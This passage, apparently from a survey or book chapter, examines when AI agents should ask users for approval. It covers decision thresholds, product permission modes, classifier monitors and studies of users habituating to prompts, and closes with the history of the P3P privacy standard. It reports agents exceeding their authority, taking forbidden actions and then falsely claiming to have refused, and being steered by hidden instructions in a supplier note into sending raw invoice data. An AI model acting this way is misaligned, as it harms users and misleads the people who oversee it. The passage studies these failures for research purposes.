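|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the wrong file to the Trash | 1 | 0.09 | Never |
| Placing an order that is easy to cancel | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 and 0.80 |
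| Buying something the shop won't take back | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.989 |
| Deleting the only copy of a thesis | 900 | 0.989 | 0.10 and 0.999 |

Actions at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom in whether the user can undo them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the request. The same instruction does not clearly cover deleting it permanently. Undo helps only if the user finds out in time, so an agent that relies on it should leave a visible record of what it did.

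Financial losses are the easiest to deal with, because the agent usually knows the amount beforehand and some shops give refunds. Disclosure is harder because it can't be undone once a stranger has read, for example, a bank statement. Effects on other people are difficult because Horvitz's calculation uses the value of each outcome to the user. An agent that cancels a colleague's meeting to free a room might count this as a success unless its developer has included the colleague's loss in the calculation.

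*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns similar considerations into rules. It says that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always need approval, and that actions affecting other people need more scrutiny than local ones. It also recommends more care when the agent is unsure what the user meant or has not taken the action before. In Horvitz's terms, both of these conditions lower p or make it harder to estimate, but they don't necessarily raise the loss.

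Rules for single actions do not determine how often a user should check a long task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when an agent should ask for confirmation during a task with many steps. The model considers only the user's time, so it suits tasks where an error just means redoing work. For high-stakes actions, the paper suggests studying mandatory checkpoints that apply however accurate the system is. It also predicts that as agents improve, the purpose of checking will shift from catching frequent errors to keeping users from becoming complacent.

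### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's calculation by subtracting separate costs for interruptions, questions, privacy, and errors or the work of undoing them. But it rejects treating authorisation as just another cost, because a large enough benefit would then outweigh it. For example, an agent sure that its user would love a £3,000 holiday could then book it without permission.

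Weld and Etzioni proposed a solution to this problem in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), five years before Horvitz's paper. They imagined a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, they wanted agents to obey built-in constraints on side effects.

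"The First Law of Robotics", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, defines two kinds of constraint on an agent. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a stated condition false at any point, even if the user orders it to. The condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. A "restore" constraint requires the agent to put things back when it has finished, such as compressing files again after searching them, but the user's goal takes priority if the two conflict.

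The agent applies the first kind of constraint while planning. Before adding an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If deleting a paper would leave no copy, the agent can back up the paper first or look for another way to free space. If neither works, it must refuse. Weld and Etzioni's constraints forbid only new violations, so a file that was already missing does not stop the agent from working, and the constraints never contradict each other.

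Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent numerical values for outcomes instead, which can express more, but feared that the agent might have to compare every possible plan to find the best. In Horvitz's model, a very large loss has a partly similar effect, because the upper threshold approaches 1 and the agent almost always asks. Weld and Etzioni's constraint is stricter, since the agent must follow it even when directly ordered not to.

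Their method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world. An agent on the internet can rely on neither assumption, and may not know whether the backup on another computer still works. Their method also requires someone to define what counts as harm. They expected users to find an agent that guarded against the users' own mistakes "extremely annoying".

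### Where products draw the line

In 2026, agent products ask before taking some actions and prohibit others, and their makers have moved actions between the two groups. When Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing content or making purchases, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. A later version of Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things Claude cannot do, along with creating accounts, executing trades and permanently deleting files, so a user's confirmation is no longer enough for these actions.

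The same guide describes how a user can approve a whole plan. The user reads what Claude intends to do and clicks once, and Claude then works within that plan. Claude must ask again before departing from the plan and before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. One question thus covers many harmless steps. This works best when the plan mentions the step that matters, such as signing up for a subscription.

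Users can also give standing permission. In one version of the guide, Anthropic offers three answers to a request: "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". Claude still checks before sensitive actions. A permission for a website is easy to understand, but it covers both reading a shop's reviews and changing the delivery address. It also doesn't show the shop what the user has allowed, which would take something like a signed spending limit.

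Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Manually approve" mode in which Claude pauses before every action. But in the side panel of Cowork, another Anthropic product, the default is "Automatically approve", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. In that mode, Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when it finds that something needs approval. Unless the user changes the setting, Claude decides when to consult them, though it does ask before opening financial sites.

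ChatGPT agent hands the task back to the user for password entry. OpenAI advises users not to type passwords into their messages and to use "takeover mode" for sensitive information. In this mode, the user types directly into the browser, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT Agent shows that there's a whole new world of AI security* explains. The user does the risky step rather than approving it, so the agent never needs to receive the password in a message. OpenAI also warns against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which leave the agent to guess at most of what the user wants. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* reported at the agent's launch that users can interrupt it or stop a task at any time.

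Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents a user from starting a large job and walking away. Auto mode instead gives most of these decisions to a second model, called a classifier. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The classifier judges the remaining actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages.

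Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules for blocking actions. They cover irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, weakening security, and interfering with shared systems or other people's jobs, which are largely the features that make mistakes serious. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude first looks for a safer way to do the task. It asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

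In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It also let through 17 percent, or about nine, of a small sample of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, has not agreed to overwriting the code's history. Anthropic regards the system as much safer than skipping approvals but arguably worse than careful approval by hand.

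### Whether models ask at the right moments

An agent that decides when to ask must recognise when it should. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

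The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Models did the job in 80.6 percent of the cases where they should have, but held back in only 59.1 percent of the cases that called for it. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something (58.5 percent) than when it only required a report (61.8 percent). Horvitz's model recommends more caution when the task would change something, since an error in a report is usually easier to correct.

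An agent should also ask before it acts. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, so their question came too late to protect the traveller. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the forbidden action and then claimed to have refused. In tasks where the problem appeared only partway through, 74 percent of failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it. These agents needed a reason to stop once they had found a problem, rather than a better estimate of when to look for one.

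Liu and colleagues count refusing and asking equally as success. Pochampally separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, because an agent may know which file to delete and still lack permission. The study gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differed in one feature. When the models judged a proposed action, they chose to go ahead less often if it was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced how often they went ahead by 0 to 65 points. For most models, whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

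So models do respond to irreversibility, at least when asked to judge an action. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, and the reference answers came from three computer science students who often disagreed. Still, the models differed a good deal in which mistake they made. In cases where most of the students would not have acted, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act 54.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.2 percent.

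All ten models asked permission less often when they had to do the work themselves than when they only judged scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgements on 48 scenarios. When it was given the same scenarios as tasks, with tools and a way to ask, it ended with a question to the user 4.2 percent of the time. The study cannot explain the drop, because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the models had to come up with the action themselves when doing the tasks. Still, a developer who checks an agent's caution by asking it about hypothetical purchases will probably overestimate how often it consults its users.

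Written rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three models policies that settled whether to act or ask, and the models chose correctly between 97.3 and 100 percent of the time. In all six errors, a model asked when it should have acted. The cases were synthetic and simpler than most real errands, but the results suggest that "ask before any permanent deletion" is a safer instruction than "ask when appropriate". Such a rule helps only with cases its author thought of. In other cases, the agent has to judge whether the user's words cover the action, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its errors on that judgment.

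AuthorizationBench tests agents on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. According to Pochampally's summary, agents overstepped in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, more often under ordinary pressure to finish the job than because of planted instructions. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. This suggests that asking may prevent overreach, although the more careful agents may simply have asked more.

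The wording of the question also affects whether the agent goes ahead. Pochampally answered every question from eight of the models with the same sentence of approval. After a simple request for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. After a question about timing, it did so in only a third, because "yes" does not answer "now or tomorrow?" Having to reply twice interrupts the user twice, so an agent that needs both a fact and permission should ask in a way that lets the user give both in one reply.

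## Whether approval prompts catch bad actions

Horvitz's thresholds for when an agent should ask depend on users catching its mistakes, but people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. Psychologists call this habituation. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and soon clicks "yes" without reading the prompt.

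### Browser warnings and app permissions

Researchers studied approval prompts on phones and in browsers long before software agents used them. Android used to list an app's permissions on a screen just before installation. In a 2012 study, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

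A year later, Felt and Devdatta Akhawe published a study of 25.4 million browser warnings. They found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2 percent of its warnings about insecure connections, according to Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a company blog post. Some of those users were probably right to continue, since a harmless site may have let its security certificate expire. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) conclude from this research that when consent dialogs look like familiar boilerplate, people accept them by rule of thumb, and that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

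Answering an agent's prompts takes more effort than answering Android's did. The Android screen appeared once per app, while an agent may prompt the user dozens of times in an afternoon, often about a different command each time. The user has to judge both what the command does and whether it suits the task.

### Anthropic's test of its own product

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Neither figure proves that people had stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. Anthropic also noted that users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. But someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap does not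 measure attention alone.

Anthropic reported that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the approval checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

Anthropic tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

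When shown approval prompts, testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The classifier and the testers both missed another 110. Blocking every command that either rejected would have raised the share of bad commands caught from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent.

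Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. From August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. On October 22, the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week.

Anthropic sells the product, chose the dangerous commands and benefits when customers let Claude run longer. Its testers had none of their own files to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. It is also unclear how much they knew about programming, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart caption. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that constant approval does not keep people safe, but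 wanted more independent confirmation that the classifier does.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

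### Independent studies

People in other studies did better than Anthropic's testers, though still badly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some saw a conventional short prompt, while others saw more detail or a summary of the action's consequences.

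| Study | Who answered | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People refused a larger share of bad requests in the studies where bad requests were common. Participants who see a suspicious request every few minutes have reason to keep checking, whereas someone using an agent at work may go days without one. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use in this respect. But the studies also differed in other ways. Yan described every action in plain language, and the average participant finished the study in about 11 minutes, leaving little time to get tired.

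Yan's participants were much more careful about some actions than others. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals Yan counts as failures may have come from people who thought the call was a good idea.

Developers report inattention in their daily work too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of programming agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without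 close review than those who did not (70 against 43 percent). This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are paying enough attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects.

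### When reading the prompt is not enough

Inattention explains only some of the bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt left out information users needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

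Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which even a careful reader would probably approve a bad action. A user tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

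The proposed remedy was a summary prompt that repeats the instruction, shows the exact action and explains that the file came from the raw rows. A separate monitor records what the agent does and supplies this information, so the prompt doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Participants approved 55 percent of the violations with a short prompt, 43.3 percent when they could also see the exact details of the action, 32.5 percent with a full log and 24.2 percent with the summary. The gap between the log and the summary could be chance, but the overall drop is large. Decisions also took longer with the summary, at a median of 33.2 seconds compared with 16.3 for the short prompt, and participants wrongly refused 14.2 percent of the legitimate requests, up from 8.3 percent.

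### The coffee machine with an inattentive user

These rates can replace the perfect user in the example of the half-price coffee machine, which is worth 10 if the user wants it and costs 90 if not. A question costs 1. Suppose that the user misses 86.4 percent of the agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did. If p is the probability that the agent is right, asking is now worth

10p − 0.864 × 90(1 − p) − 1 = 87.76p − 78.76

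Asking is the best choice only when p is between about 0.897 and 0.918. Below that range doing nothing is better, and above it buying without asking is better. With a user who always answered correctly, asking was best between 0.10 and 0.989. Even within the narrower range asking helps little. At p = 0.90 it is worth 0.22 on average, compared with 8 with the perfect user.

For deleting the only copy of a thesis, where a mistake means a loss of 900, the range of probabilities in which the agent should ask shrinks from 0.10–0.999 to 0.989–0.992. A higher loss normally gives an agent more reason to ask, but here the user would approve most wrong deletions, so the agent should nearly always leave the thesis alone.

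More generally, if the user catches a share q of the mistakes, asking instead of buying outright saves 90q(1 − p) on average and costs 1. At p = 0.90, where buying and doing nothing are equally good, asking helps only if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. The testers caught 13.6 percent overall, which is just enough, but only about 5 percent after 50 prompts, so at that point the agent should never ask about the coffee machine.

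Applying the testers' rate to shopping is only an illustration, since people probably notice an unwanted coffee machine more easily than a dangerous command in a test project. At the 59.6 percent catch rate of Yan's participants, asking would be best between about 0.81 and 0.98.

The calculation also treats each question as separate, although a question may make the user less attentive to later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. It argues that routine questions use up attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous one, so the safest number of questions is lower than the maximum.

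### The alternatives and what they cost the user

Asking for approval less often may help, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts would not have made them reliable. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing instructions before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But after statistical adjustment, these participants blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action individually.

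These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 instructions, so most decisions came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and they felt as much in control as everyone else. It is unclear why they approved so many, though they may have assumed that the rules were already protecting them.

A developer might try to reduce prompts by having the agent learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may result from fatigue. An agent that did so could stop asking about actions the user had approved only because they were tired.

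A user who approves a whole plan makes one decision, at a time when they are likely to be paying attention, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. The agent also writes the plan, so it can influence which approach the user takes.

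*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an Anthropic trial of how strongly an agent can influence people's decisions. Fifty professional analysts used an agent to study some data and recommend a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. On the analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices. Since both options were defensible, the analysts had not made a mistake. But they might well have recommended something else if the coin had landed the other way, so it is doubtful how far they were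 acting on their own reasons.

A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage, works no matter how tired the user is. Users also stay in charge of the boundary because they know what it is. However, the agent can do fewer things. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent that orders groceries has to reach the shop, so the nearest equivalent to a sandbox would be a payment card with a small balance.

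An automated checker such as Anthropic's classifier leaves the agent freer and did far better than the testers, but it means a model decides whether an action is within what the user wanted. The model may recognise a command that would wipe a database, but it has no special knowledge of whether the user wants a coffee machine. Auto mode also overrides some of the user's choices. While it is on, Anthropic suspends any rule the user has written that would let almost any command skip the classifier. The classifier never approves sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Users can at least see these limits and get around them.

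Checkers can also miss attacks. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a subtler attack, in which a software project's testing instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program that secretly steals data.

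Some customers keep certain decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic marketing article, quotes a manager at Garner Health who configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people, because he does not want Claude to communicate for him.

Undo requires the least of the user, who can judge a finished result instead of guessing what a command will do. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses. But users must notice damage before they can undo it, and only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

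### Whether a reflexive click makes the user responsible

Suppose a user clicks "yes" on the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon without reading it, and the agent deletes a folder that a colleague was using. The user could have read the prompt, and may have been the only person who could have stopped the deletion. People blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out tired, even though he had no control once he was asleep. Similarly, a user who stopped reading prompts an hour earlier chose to carry on and saved time by doing so. If an unread approval never counted, careless users could escape blame by pointing to their own carelessness. An engineer at the software company Gusto, whom Vorwerck quotes, accepts this even when a classifier does the checking: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

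On the other side, fault normally means failing to meet the standard of a reasonable person. If about 95 percent of people miss a dangerous command after 50 prompts, it is hard to call a user who misses one unusually careless. A common practice can still be negligent, as when most drivers on a road are speeding. But drivers can easily slow down, whereas effort does not remove the limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described. A provider that has measured this miss rate and still relies on the prompts puts its users in Elish's moral crumple zone. Clicking to approve a command under these conditions also falls short of informed consent.

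The user's share of the blame depends largely on whether reading the prompt would have helped. If the prompt named the shared folder, the user's inattention contributed to the loss, and the user is partly to blame. If it showed only "python3 setup.py", a careful reader would probably have approved it too, so the user's carelessness made no difference and the blame belongs more with whoever designed the prompt.

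Even a user who is not to blame remains accountable to the colleague, and should help to recover the files.

Someone who turns off the prompts altogether makes one deliberate decision, with time to think about it, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for that than for the sixtieth prompt they click through. Many people who now use auto mode have neither turned off the prompts nor clicked through them, because Anthropic made auto mode the default. If the classifier lets the agent delete the colleague's folder, the company cannot cite a click by the user as proof that a human approved it.

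## P3P and the attempt to automate privacy choices

When people stop reading prompts, a developer can instead ask for their preferences once, in advance, and have software apply them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the Web, tried this with the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. Websites published their data practices in a fixed vocabulary, users told their browser what they would accept, and the browser compared the two.

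*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification* (Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the idea with a shopper called Sheila. She visits an online shop whose home page collects only ordinary access logs. She has told her browser that she doesn't mind this, so the page opens without a message. At the checkout, the shop asks for her name, address, card number and telephone number. If she has asked for a warning whenever a site wants her telephone number, the browser interrupts her. If she has asked for one only when a site would pass the number on or use it for something besides her order, she can buy her goods without a prompt, because the shop's policy says it does neither. This more precise instruction works only if the shop describes its practices truthfully.

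### From negotiation to a statement

Work on P3P began in June 1997, according to a W3C timeline. In early designs, a browser could turn down a site's terms and bargain over them for several rounds. The group working on the protocol would not advise developers on bargaining tactics (W3C, 1998), so the outcome would have depended partly on who had the better software. According to Lorrie Cranor (2002), the AT&T researcher who chaired the P3P working group, the group cut the negotiation to a single round and then removed it. It also dropped a feature for sending users' personal details to sites automatically.

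Accounts differ on why P3P dropped negotiation and automatic data transfer. The American advocacy group EPIC reported that the developers had found negotiation too burdensome for users and expected wide opposition to automatic transfers. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's attributed the loss of data transfer mainly to commercial sites, which had already built their own forms and did not want a new mechanism. Cranor and colleagues wrote that they had cut features to get a first version into use quickly.

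A patent dispute with a company called Intermind also held P3P up for a year, according to a W3C slide. In October 1999 a law firm advised that P3P did not infringe the patent because it included neither negotiation nor data transfer. Both features had already been cut by then, so the opinion does not show that the patent caused the cuts, but it gave the W3C a good reason not to restore the features.

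The cuts left users with less say. Unlike Kasbah's agents, which could haggle over the price of a CD, a P3P browser could not negotiate with a shop about collecting a telephone number. If Sheila disliked the shop's terms, she could only accept them or shop elsewhere.

The W3C made P3P 1.0 an official Recommendation on April 16, 2002. KDnuggets' *W3C approves P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences)* (2002) reported that, by Cranor's count, six of the ten most popular websites and 30 percent of the top 100 already used it.

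### Policies and preferences

A P3P policy is a file that software can read, which identifies the company and lists what data it collects, why, who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. A site can have different policies for different parts, because a shop may collect more at its checkout than on its home page, so the browser first looks for a second file that shows which policy applies where. Sites declare only what they do, so a site that leaves out a practice is in effect claiming not to engage in it.

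For the user's side, the working group drafted a language called APPEL, in which preferences are a list of rules. As Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori (2002), in *A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)*, explain, the browser tries the rules in order, and the first one that fits the site's policy decides what happens. The browser can request the page normally, request it while sending as little information as possible, or block it. It can also ask the user first. Their example has five rules:

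1. Block sites that pass identifying data to third parties.
2. Accept any request from the user's bank if only the bank and its agents receive the data.
3. Accept sites that collect only browsing records and the type of browser, if they name a body that handles disputes.
4. Accept sites that collect only the user's name, for purposes other than marketing and with assurances from two named organisations, but ask her first.
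5. In all other cases, send as little as possible and ask her.

If rule 5 came first, the browser would ask about every site, because that rule matches every site. A less obvious problem is that the plain-language version of the example puts the bank after the rule about names, while the coded version puts it before. If the bank asks only for the user's name and has both assurances, she sees a question under the plain-language order but not under the coded order. Her wishes conflict, because she wants to know whenever a site collects her name but also trusts her bank with anything. The browser settles the conflict by the order of the rules, and she may never find out that there was one.

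An APPEL rule could also treat two policies differently even if they meant the same thing, as W3C's *Future work proposal P3P* acknowledged in December 2002. *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P* proposed a replacement the next year, and APPEL never got beyond a draft.

Cranor and colleagues did not expect ordinary people to write such rules. Users could import a set someone else had written or make choices through a simpler interface. AT&T's Privacy Bird, an add-on for Internet Explorer, took the second approach. It showed a green bird if a site's policy matched the user's preferences, a red one if it did not, and a yellow one if the site had no policy it could read. Like the Mozilla cookie sidebar, it informed users without requiring them to respond.

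### How Internet Explorer 6 judged a cookie

Most people who used P3P did so without knowing it, through Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6. The browser relied on a short form, the compact policy, which is a string of codes, or "tokens", that a site sends with a cookie. The site sends the string in an HTTP header, a part of the server's reply that the browser reads but does not display.

Microsoft (2001) explained that the browser would consider both a cookie's compact policy and whether the cookie came from the visited site or a third party. Microsoft called a cookie "unsatisfactory" if the site used identifying information for secondary purposes without giving the user a choice. At the default setting, Medium, the browser rejected third-party cookies that were unsatisfactory or had no compact policy. It kept unsatisfactory cookies from the visited site only until the end of the session.

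Suppose that an advertising network places a cookie on a newspaper's page with this header:

P3P: CP="NON CUR TEL OUR IND PHY"

The tokens mean that the network gives people no access to their data (NON), uses it to provide the requested service (CUR) and for telephone marketing (TEL), shares it only with companies that help with these uses (OUR), and may keep it indefinitely (IND). The data includes names, addresses or phone numbers (PHY). The browser rejects the cookie because the network uses identifying information for a secondary purpose, telephone marketing, and gives people no choice about the calls, since TEL has no letter after it. If the network changes TEL to TELo, meaning that people can opt out, the browser accepts the cookie.

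| What the advertising network sends with its cookie | Internet Explorer 6 at the default setting |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejects the cookie |
| A policy with telephone marketing and no choice | Rejects the cookie |
| The same policy with an opt-out | Accepts the cookie |
| A header of words that are not P3P tokens | Accepts the cookie |

The result in the last row follows from how the filter worked. It searched for forbidden combinations of tokens, ignored any token it did not recognise, and never checked whether the required tokens were there. Microsoft's *Privacy Templates* describes a default of accepting any cookie whose policy matched no rule. A sample settings file from Microsoft has a separate default for cookies with no policy. A header full of nonsense counted as a policy, so the filter applied the default for unmatched policies and accepted the cookie.

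It makes sense for browsers to ignore unknown words, because later versions of a standard can then add vocabulary without breaking older browsers. But under P3P, leaving out a practice amounted to denying it, so browsers treated a site that declared nothing they recognized as one that collected nothing.

### The 2010 study and the dispute with Google

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and checked them automatically for invalid, missing or contradictory tokens. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34 percent. Internet Explorer's default filter would have let through about 98 percent of the faulty policies. Only 21 percent of all the sites had the full policy that the standard required alongside the compact one.

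Some errors were innocent typos, such as TIA for TAI, but others were harder to excuse. Amazon's compact policy was the single word AMZN, and in 2009 Facebook's had been HONK. Microsoft recommended an invalid policy, "CAO PSA OUR", on its own support pages to fix a problem with cookies inside frames, and that policy turned up 2,756 times. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and did not consider whether their policies were accurate.

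The sample consisted of sites that sent compact policies, many of them from an old search index, so it does not show how common misuse was across the Web. A few hosting companies also account for a large part of the total, and the share with errors falls to 24 percent when counted by domain. However, an automatic check cannot detect a false policy that is correctly formed. A blog post had recommended a header that would survive any privacy setting, and Leon and colleagues found it at 4,360 sites. The header contained none of the errors they tested for. None of the 30 of these sites they examined by hand had a privacy policy that properly matched the header, and they could find no privacy policy in ordinary language at half of them.

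In February 2012, after a researcher reported that Google had got around cookie settings in Apple's Safari, Microsoft accused Google of doing the same in Internet Explorer. Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies* reported that the British privacy regulator had asked Google to explain. Google's header began "This is not a P3P policy!" and linked to an explanation. A person reading the header would have understood it, but it contained no tokens that Internet Explorer recognized, so the browser accepted the cookie.

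In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, published by AdExchanger, Rachel Whetstone, Google's head of communications and policy, called Microsoft's use of P3P "widely non-operational" and cited the 2010 study. She argued that sites could not practically comply while offering newer features, such as Facebook's "Like" buttons and signing in to other sites with a Google account. She was right that Microsoft had known about the loophole and had recommended an invalid policy itself. But neither fact helped Internet Explorer's users, whose browser was supposed to block third-party cookies that came without an acceptable privacy policy. Google could have sent an accurate policy and accepted that the browser might block some features.

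Microsoft later added a stricter check to Internet Explorer 10 and 11. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes a test page with six third-party cookies. The default setting blocked two cookies that had no policy, and accepted two with valid policies and two with nonsense policies. With the strict option on, the browser also blocked the two with nonsense policies. But users had to find the option on an "Advanced" tab, and the strict check could not catch a false policy that used real tokens. Microsoft removed P3P support in Windows 10.

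### Why it failed

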